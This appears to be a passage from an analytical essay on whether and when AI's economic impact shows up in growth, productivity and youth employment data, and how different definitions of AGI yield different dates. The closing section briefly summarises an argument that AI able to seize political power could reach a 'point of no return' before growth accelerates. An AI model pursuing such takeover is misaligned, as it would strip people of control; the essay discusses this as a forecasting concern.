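None of these estimates compares the economy with what it would have been without AI. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) calls the Fed staff's calculation a "mechanical decomposition" because it leaves out efficiency gains elsewhere and extra spending by people whose shares rose. The calculation also leaves out what the economy would have produced instead.

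Goldman economists tried to estimate how much other activity AI investment displaces. They expected AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, or some 2 percent of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Profit margins on data centre construction are more than twice as high as on other projects, so builders have moved towards it. AI companies' borrowing has raised other firms' borrowing costs by only about 0.05 percentage points, which may have reduced those firms' investment by $10 billion. The economists concluded that people have exaggerated both AI's contribution to growth and the amount of other activity it displaces. Morningstar suggests that the Federal Reserve may be responding to the boom by keeping interest rates higher. In that case, AI's main effect so far might be on interest rates, with little effect on GDP.

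Even a perfect estimate of what the boom added would not show whether AI makes people more productive. During construction, a data centre that will stand empty adds as much to GDP as one that will be heavily used. The boost to growth also fades unless spending keeps rising. If AI investment rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, and all the equipment is made at home, it adds about a percentage point to growth that year, but almost nothing the next year if it stays at 2 percent. Higher productivity could keep adding to growth for decades.

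Soto and colleagues grouped industries by their exposure to AI to look for a productivity effect. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries, such as finance and information, than in construction or hospitality. But the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time, so the difference is weak evidence of anything new. Soto and colleagues judged in July 2026 that the economy was in a "buildout phase". Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries that gave a similar picture. Just under 70 percent of their firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity and more than 90 percent reported none on employment.

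### Jobs for young workers

Studies of employment face the same problem, but they can compare groups of workers instead of relying on a single national total. The best known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, then compare employment by age.

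Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

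The 13 percent decline that made the study famous in 2025 isn't directly comparable with this 19 percent. The 13 percent came from a regression that adjusted for anything affecting a whole firm at once, and a later version using the same approach gave 16 percent. The 19 percent comes from the simpler comparison, which already showed a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by 4 points since then, rather than the 6 points between 13 and 19.

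Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of the confounders. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed groups at about 18 percentage points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference, which is evidence that neither the tax change nor the end of the pandemic hiring boom fully explains the gap. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only to about 15 points.

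Education matters much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who went to college, the gap falls by half, to about 9 points. This drop is hard to interpret. If AI is best at knowledge people learn from textbooks, then adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But if school closures left recent graduates less prepared, education is a confounder, and the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

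The gap also began to move before ChatGPT existed. Young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed group by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took them below their relative position before the pandemic. Most of that further drop came after 2022, so a return to normal can't explain it.

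A more serious doubt is how well ADP's customers represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 points in the ADP data but by only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey figure's margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them.

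### Comparing people and firms that use AI with those that don't

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured AI use directly instead of relying on exposure. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development, at 7,000 Danish workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024.

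Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences. If the pay of chatbot users rose by 6 percent after ChatGPT appeared and the pay of similar non-users also rose by 6 percent, the estimated effect is zero. Interest rates and other national conditions in Denmark don't distort the estimate as long as they affect both groups equally. They found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

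They also found falling employment among young Danish workers in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff, employment would probably fall faster at the firms that use it.

US data suggest otherwise. Wells describes a study in which Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger examined the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They found that junior employment dropped sharply after firms adopted AI, mainly because the firms hired fewer people. The results may differ partly because the studies identified adopters differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about their employers' policies. They say the US study relied on job advertisements that mention AI skills. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganising in other ways.

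Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses effects that reach both. If a law firm that uses AI takes clients from one that doesn't, the firm without AI may stop hiring juniors, and the comparison will make AI look good for employment. A firm may also hire less before it adopts AI because it expects AI to do the work in two years. The Danish records end in 2024, before AI agents became common at work. The study is good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on pay in Denmark, but much weaker evidence about the United States in 2026.

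Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale examined the whole US labour market in the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was in wide use. They measured this change with a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. If clerks go from 10 percent of workers to 8, and nurses from 10 percent to 12, the index is 2 percent. The researchers also found no sign that employment or unemployment depended on an occupation's exposure to AI. A 2026 update reached much the same conclusion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

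The Yale and ADP results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall among these exposed young workers is about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, which would hardly change an index for the whole workforce.

In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured workers' exposure to AI by combining estimates of what language models could do with data on what people use them for, giving more weight to automated uses. According to Digital Applied (2026), they found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. But unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work, so they omit a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring.

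### Reading the figures for 2026

A forecaster deciding today whether AI had changed the US economy would have three figures to interpret. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. According to the *International Business Times*, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929.

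The growth figure alone is weak evidence about AI. Axios attributed the upward revision to both consumer spending and business investment in AI, and a net estimate would have to subtract the imports. Growth estimates for a single quarter can also be unreliable. The BEA, which compiles the US accounts, put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.4 percent measured by spending but 2.4 percent measured by incomes, although the two should in principle be equal.

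Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is well above the 1.0 percent average that Morningstar gives for 2010 to 2019, but only slightly above the 1.9 percent average for 2020 to 2025. The improvement began well before most firms used AI. Morningstar suggests that firms short of workers may have invested in labour-saving technology other than AI.

The investment boom can lower the labour share, which looks like the best evidence of automation, without replacing any workers. Suppose national income is $100 and workers receive $50. If chipmakers earn an extra $1 of profit from data centres and nobody's job or pay changes, labour's share falls from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. A question about whether the share will drop below half could therefore resolve "yes" just because AI companies bought many chips.

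### Ways to write the question

The simplest remedy is to leave out the causal clause and ask only whether the statistic crosses the threshold. Anyone can then resolve the question from a published table. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict tariffs, recessions and interest rates along with AI. If AI has a 10 percent chance of pushing growth past 4 percent next year and an ordinary boom independently has a 20 percent chance, the right forecast is 28 percent, and most of that comes from the chance of an ordinary boom.

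Comparing industries removes some of this noise, because a recession or an interest rate rise would affect all of them to some extent. For example, one could ask whether productivity will grow at least 2 points faster in industries highly exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. Soto and colleagues say that a widening gap could be early evidence of productivity gains from AI. But productivity in finance and construction followed different trends before AI, so whoever writes the question has to decide how large a gap would be unusual.

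A question can also be about what a particular study will report. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* regularly updates the ADP results, so forecasters could get an answer within months. But the researchers may change their methods. Someone who saw the 13 percent figure in 2025 and asked whether it would reach 15 percent would have written a question that was already true by the measure the study now uses. Naming the exact measure avoids this problem, but it commits everyone to the old method even after the researchers have found a better one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also do not claim to measure what AI caused, so a question based on their number would still leave open whether AI caused the change.

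An expert panel could weigh all the evidence, including kinds of studies devised after the question was written. But forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion, which could depend heavily on who was on it. A panel with Furman, Hatzius and the St. Louis Fed's economists would have had trouble agreeing on AI's economic effect in 2025. The question would at least have to specify what world without AI to compare against, how the panel votes and what happens if it splits. Panels also cost money, and a question that resolves in 2045 needs someone to appoint the experts later, since some of them may not have started their careers yet.

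The last option is to set a threshold so high that no other cause could plausibly reach it. Stockpiling before the tariffs moved quarterly growth by almost 5 percentage points, but the effect nearly cancelled out within half a year. No change in taxes or immigration could make a large rich economy grow by 20 percent a year. Recoveries are the main exception. US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened. Erdil and Besiroglu's rule of counting only growth beyond the previous peak excludes recoveries. But a question with such a high threshold misses any smaller effect, however important. It would resolve as "no" even if AI raised growth from 2 percent a year to 4, which would make the economy almost 50 percent larger after 20 years than it would have been without AI.

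## Whether a small economic effect shows that ability is missing

Even if economists agreed that AI had so far changed the economy very little, they could still disagree about why. AI systems may be unable to do most jobs, or firms may be slow to use systems that can. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the systems lack the ability. He calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", slang for an excuse people use to avoid admitting a disappointment.

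### Patel's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A digital worker with human-level ability would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee. It could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers struggle to tell how good a job applicant is, but they could simply run another copy of a model that had already done well.
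2. Firms hire people all the time despite the trouble, and pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year.
3. If AI were as able as those workers, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it. They spend far less.
4. AI is therefore not as able as those workers.

Patel says AI companies' revenue is 10,000 times smaller than knowledge workers' earnings. This seems to overstate the gap. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, a factor of 10,000 would put AI companies' revenue at $3 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026. The true factor was closer to 1,000, which is still large enough to support his argument.

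To support the first step, Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. An immigrant engineer can find useful work without waiting for anyone to redesign the economy, and Byrnes expects AGI to do the same. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do without supervision, including founding companies and learning new skills, and adds that it does not exist yet. People who think of AI as a new technology tend to expect a slow transition. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, for example, gives a guess of decades.

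Patel thinks current models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. Earlier in 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at simple tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He still hired people, because they improved with feedback, while a model lost what it had learned when each session ended.

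He also defends people who make their criteria for AGI stricter as models improve. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Gemini 3 did not, so he concluded that his idea of what the work requires had been too narrow. He expects this to happen again, with models earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

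Making the test of ability harder when the economic effect is smaller than expected is a reasonable way to learn what jobs involve. But if forecasters do this every time, they can never find that ability arrived before impact.

### Replies

*Dwarkesh Patel is WRONG about the "Output Gap"*, an essay written in reply, disputes the first step. Before a firm lets an AI agent into its systems, it has to decide which files the agent may open, satisfy its auditors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Most firms wrote their rules for human employees and have none for agents. The essay compares AI with virtualisation, which lets one computer act as several. Virtualisation worked in the early 2000s but took nearly a decade to become standard in large firms.

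Immigrants have an advantage over AI systems here, because the law already covers people. An engineer from abroad can sign a contract to design a bridge, and the client can sue if it collapses. But immigrants also integrate slowly where they face different rules. A foreign surgeon may need years of exams and supervised practice before operating alone.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic itself warned investors about these problems, saying it was unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind the organisation using it and that human reviewers might not keep pace. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises a paper's prediction that checking AI's work will become the main job left for people once machines can do most tasks. In that case, a shortage of competent checkers could limit the use of even a very able system. Patel could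 answer that firms check AI so closely because it makes mistakes a good employee would not, which would make part of the trust problem an ability problem.

Some of this dispute is about what to call the same obstacle. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that nobody will build a separate training programme for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a new employee just learns. He would call this a missing ability, while his critics could call it adoption work that the laboratory has not yet done. To settle this, a capability definition has to specify how much preparation the system gets before the test.

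The third step also has a weakness that has little to do with slow adoption. AI companies would earn trillions only if they had enough chips and could charge close to human wages. Trammell and Korinek thought existing Nvidia chips could run 10 million virtual researchers, which would bring in $1 trillion a year at $100,000 each. A shortage of chips could explain why revenue was not $30 trillion, and even why it was only $30 billion if a human-level system needed about 30 times as much computing as a brain. Once chips were plentiful, competition could hold revenue down instead. If AI did all $30 trillion of the work at 1 percent of the wage, its suppliers would earn $300 billion.

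Other critics accept that some ability is missing but doubt that much is. AI's abilities are uneven, and one bad step can make a project fail. If a project has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it finishes 36 percent of projects without an error. At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent without one. So a modest improvement could turn a system that few firms would trust into one that many would buy. Patel similarly argues that the best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, so a model that matches the median worker will be worth less than one would expect from its test scores, while a model that matches the best could have an explosive effect.

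### Amodei's middle position

Few people who expect AGI soon say it is already here. In February 2026 Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He said if a data centre held what he calls a "country of geniuses", everyone in Washington would know it. He therefore accepts a version of Patel's inference, that a large enough ability could not stay hidden for long.

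But he does not think limits on AI's ability explain all of the delay. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can start using almost at once. Start-ups adopt it many months before a large company that sells food, because the large company must get it through legal and security reviews, explain the cost to its leaders and plan how to give it to perhaps 3,000 developers.

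Amodei had a roughly 50/50 hunch that the country of geniuses would exist within one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in another year or two, or five at most, though he doubted it would take that long. His spending plans reflected this uncertainty. If Anthropic bought enough computing to support $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) describes this risk as his reason for spending more cautiously than his rivals.

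### How much a small effect should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a system released three years ago can do most office work. The economy has changed little since then. If the system can't do the work, assume that the effect was certain to be small. If it can, let L be the probability that the effect would still be small after three years. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that the system has the ability is now

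0.5L / (0.5L + 0.5) = L / (L + 1).

The probability falls from 50 percent to 41 percent if L is 0.7, and to 9 percent if L is 0.1. The forecasters in these two cases started with the same odds and saw the same economy, so they disagree only about the lag.

L can be converted into a median lag of m years. If an able system that has not yet had a large effect has the same chance each year of starting to have one, L is 2^(−3/m).

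| Median lag | Probability that an able system's effect is still small after three years | Probability of ability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 10% | 9% |
| 2 years | 35% | 26% |
| 5.8 years | 70% | 41% |
| 30 years | 93% | 48% |

Patel's argument works only if the lag is short, near the top of the table. Amodei's guess is close to the second row, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the largest effects to take decades, would be near the bottom. With the lag in the last row, three years of ordinary growth is almost no evidence that ability is missing. Adoption also tends to start slowly and then speed up, so at the longer lags a small effect is even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

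The example assumes that the forecaster knows when the system became available, which matters a great deal when companies release new models every few months. Suppose that the ability, if it exists, is equally likely to have arrived three years ago or last month. Nobody would expect a large effect after one month, so even with the shortest lag in the table, L rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.55. The forecaster should then give a 35 percent probability that the ability exists, instead of 9 percent. A small effect so far is much stronger evidence that the models of three years ago lacked the ability than that the latest models lack it.

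### What happened in 2026

Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Revenue has since grown faster than that suggests. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $105 billion in August, so a $30 trillion wage bill was about 300 times their revenue, down from 1,000 times. If their revenue doubles once more, it will reach the hundreds of billions that Patel expected by 2030.

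Growth has also slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, and OpenAI's was roughly flat in the autumn. Amodei had described a curve on which Anthropic's annualised revenue would go from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $100 billion at the end. It was $68 billion in the third quarter, and another quarter of 47 percent growth would bring it to $100 billion. But 47 percent a quarter is less than fivefold growth a year, about half the tenfold rate of the previous three years. Price cuts and discounts caused part of the slowdown, taking about $600 million off third-quarter revenue.

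None of this shows whether ability or adoption had been holding revenue back, because both increased at once. Firms were buying more AI during the same period that METR's 50 percent time horizon grew about fivefold, from GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

To separate the two, someone would have to see what firms did with a model that had stopped improving. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that even if progress stalled completely, developers could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years, but Patel thought that in that case less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. Progress has not stalled, so neither prediction has been tested.

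### Coding as a test case

Programming is the best place to look for evidence about the lag, because AI became good at it early and developers adopted it quickly. Once the tools were good enough, many developers started using them within months, and large companies shortened their usual purchasing procedures to get them. This seems at first to support Patel. If AI were equally good at accounting or legal work, one might expect similar growth there within a year or two, and its absence would be a sign that the ability was missing. Patel's explanation for why coding came first is that a codebase is a written record of much that a new employee would otherwise have to learn, so a model can read it instead of learning on the job.

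The details also give his critics some support. Start-ups and large companies had access to the same versions of Claude Code, so differences in the model can't explain a gap of many months between them. The tool may, however, work less well on a large company's old software. The developers in He and colleagues' study also needed months of practice before their output doubled.

Coding also provides a counterexample to the simplest version of the inference, since AI could write code despite the shortage of new software. In the February interview, Patel asked why there was no "renaissance of software" if AI was so good at writing it. He mentioned a trial in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei said that AI was already writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, but he put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from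 perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. Demirer and colleagues later found a similar gap on GitHub between the code that developers wrote and the software they released.

Patel can reply that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job, and Amodei agrees. Amodei describes milestones that run from AI writing 90 percent of the lines, to AI doing 90 percent of an engineer's tasks, to employers needing 90 percent fewer engineers, and he calls the first "a very weak criterion". The lack of a software boom was fairly good evidence that AI had not reached the last milestone, but poor evidence that it had not reached the first.

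The lag in coding is probably shorter than in most other work, because developers can test a program before relying on it and don't need a licence to let AI write one. Hospitals have to consider harm to patients, regulation and lawsuits, so L should be higher there. Freelance design is closer to coding, because clients can hire whomever they like and reject bad work. If AI wins few freelance design jobs, missing ability is a likely reason. The low early scores on the Remote Labor Index also supported that explanation.

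## When the two definitions give different dates

Anyone who expects slow adoption should give a later date for economic impact than for ability. But slow adoption can't fully explain why dates in expert surveys are decades apart, because one of the widest gaps is between the answers to two questions about ability.

### How wording moves a date

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked another 774 the same question about every occupation. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and estimated a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. In the 2022 survey the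 dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of more than a century.

The respondents' answers count against one suggested explanation, that the word "occupation" made people think of physical work. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named one they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. None of the top five categories was a manual trade, although health care, with 56, includes physical work such as surgery.

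The 2025 journal version of the paper drops that explanation, along with the suggestion that respondents were thinking of adoption. It still lists two differences between the questions. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the researchers asked about occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be especially hard to automate. The second difference seems more important, because automating "every occupation" sounds much further off to someone who has just pictured the hardest one. But AI Impacts did not vary the order of the questions, so nobody can be sure that it is.

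Even the 2047 date is an average of two quite different answers. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, the answer was 2040, then 17 years away. When it gave them specific years and asked for the probability by each, the chance reached 50 percent in 2057, then 34 years away.

A forecaster can't measure the adoption lag by subtracting one survey's date for ability from another survey's date for impact, because differences in wording alone could account for much of the gap.

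### A more exact milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI much more tightly. The system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also had to be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.

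The median expert expected AGI of this kind in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80 percent likely. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Assuming arrival before 2100, they gave a 75 percent chance by 2065, which implies about 60 percent overall (0.8 × 0.75). A straight line between these two overall chances reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

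The institute also asked what most of its own panel would agree on, so a forecaster had to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology, and the panel can easily be wrong about the technology. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal describes an earlier question about panelists' future opinions, where people misreported the answers as ordinary probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 20 percent of the panel will call AI progress rapid and that those people will be wrong. The forecaster's right answer is 20 percent, even though they give rapid progress no chance.

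The panel also judged AI's likely impact in 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts on average gave a 24 percent chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11 percent chance that it would rank even higher, with the rise of humans. These add up to a 35 percent chance of something like Karnofsky's transition. Yet the median expert's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but some experts apparently expect AI to have an impact that large before any system passes the institute's test.

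Other forecasts cover a still wider range:

| What has to happen | Whose forecast | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| AI is better than people at every cognitive task | Participants in a forecasting survey about 2025 | 2030 |
| World growth speeds up about tenfold | David Roodman's growth model, as Kokotajlo reads it | 2037 |
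| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI outperforms leading professionals in every non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The date for programmers comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo moved his forecast forward from late 2029. The 2030 date comes from the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

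Definitions don't explain all of the spread in dates. "Every cognitive task" is in most respects at least as demanding as the institute's threshold of 90 percent of tasks, yet its date is 20 years earlier. Respondents to the AI Futures Project's survey were probably more optimistic about the speed of progress.

The growth date differs from the others because it uses no information about AI. Roodman fitted a model to thousands of years of world output, and its median projection becomes infinite in 2047. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* estimates from the chart that output would double between about 2037 and 2040, fast enough to meet Cotra's threshold. It also advises against using the model this way. The model's date for infinite output has moved later for decades because the economy keeps growing more slowly than projected.

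### What AI had done by December 2026

In November 2026 the Anthropic-affiliated mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the proof was roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and the organisations behind Lean certified it the next day. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old open question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument. US growth and productivity are still within their historical range.

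These results came far sooner than most experts expected. The researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, a category that includes the Riemann hypothesis and the other Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most confident quarter of experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. The least confident quarter gave 30 percent.

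But the same results are weaker evidence of general ability than they would have seemed in 2023. Researchers then expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem ten years after it could wire a new house, and only at about the time it could do everything else. Someone who had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a proxy for high-level machine intelligence would now wrongly conclude that machines can do every task. People also still choose the problems, suggest initial strategies and work out what the results mean, as VentureBeat points out.

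The Riemann hypothesis has been proved, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for proving it, still lists it as open. A forecasting question that used the institute's list as its source would therefore resolve as "no" today.

Several definitions in use give different verdicts on AI as it stood in December 2026:

| Definition | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Arguably met | AI has changed how mathematicians find and check proofs |
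| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Disputed | The answer depends on which cognitive tasks count and what "most" means |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Disputed | Nobody has shown that AI outperforms people at most valuable work |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Not met on public evidence | It covers every non-physical occupation |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Not met | Machines still can't do much ordinary physical work |
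| PASTA (Karnofsky) | Not met | People still direct most research |
| World growth of 20 to 30 percent if people used AI wherever it paid (Cotra) | Not directly testable | Nobody can observe an economy that uses AI everywhere it pays |
| TFP growth of three to five times its average (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Not met | Productivity growth is only slightly above its recent average |
| World growth of 10 percent (Nadella) | Not met | The world economy is growing far more slowly |

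No definition based on measured growth is close to being met. It is harder to tell whether the definitions based on ability have been met, and the debate over whether AGI has arrived is about those definitions.

### People who say AGI is here

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

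Huang had already declared in March that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In August he told investors that the milestone made little sense. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, so he stands to gain from excitement about the model. He may still be right, but he gave no test that others could use to check his claim.

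Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argue more clearly for an earlier date. They wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here because language models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this definition, AGI came years before AI could do most jobs, and its arrival is almost no evidence about the economy.

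Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field, both disagree. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data and computing. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Neither objection has much to do with economic impact. A system could do most office work even if it learned inefficiently and never had an original idea. If nobody used a system that passed Bach's test, it could have no effect on growth.

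Test scores don't settle the matter either. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI can use a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. If the pass mark were 80 percent, the choice of software would determine whether Astra passed. ARC-AGI-3's developers say even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

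It also matters which system a claim is about. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems. Astra then converted the proof into a form a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. But a definition such as PASTA allows a collection of systems, so it would be fair to add their abilities together under that definition.

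### Impact before general ability

An economy could also pass an impact test while AI failed every demanding test of general ability. Suppose one company sells robots that drive lorries, another sells robots that pack boxes and a third sells robots that build houses. None of the robots can do the others' work or write a letter, but together they could raise growth to 6 percent a year for a decade. Karnofsky included narrow routes to transformative AI for this reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would exclude these robots because it covers only non-physical work.

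According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters were about right on benchmark scores in 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. A threshold based on revenue would therefore have arrived earlier than they expected, even though the models were about as good as they predicted.

An investment boom could push growth past a low threshold even without useful AI. If the US economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent, and companies raised spending on American-made AI equipment from 2 to 5 percent of GDP in a year without displacing other spending, growth would reach about 5 percent, Nadella's figure for the developed world. Sustaining that growth for three years would be much harder, because that spending would have to reach about 11 percent of GDP.

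### Losing control before growth speeds up

Both kinds of test might also be met only after the event that some people most want to forecast. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters for planning is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. He thought there was a good chance it would come before economic growth increased noticeably.

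He treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of AI, each of which requires certain abilities and then takes some time to appear. If AI able to speed up growth arrives in 2030, but firms need eight years to build the factories and reorganise their work, growth speeds up in 2038. If AI able to seize political power arrives in 2033 and needs one year to do it, the point of no return comes in 2034, four years before growth speeds up, even though the dangerous abilities arrived later.

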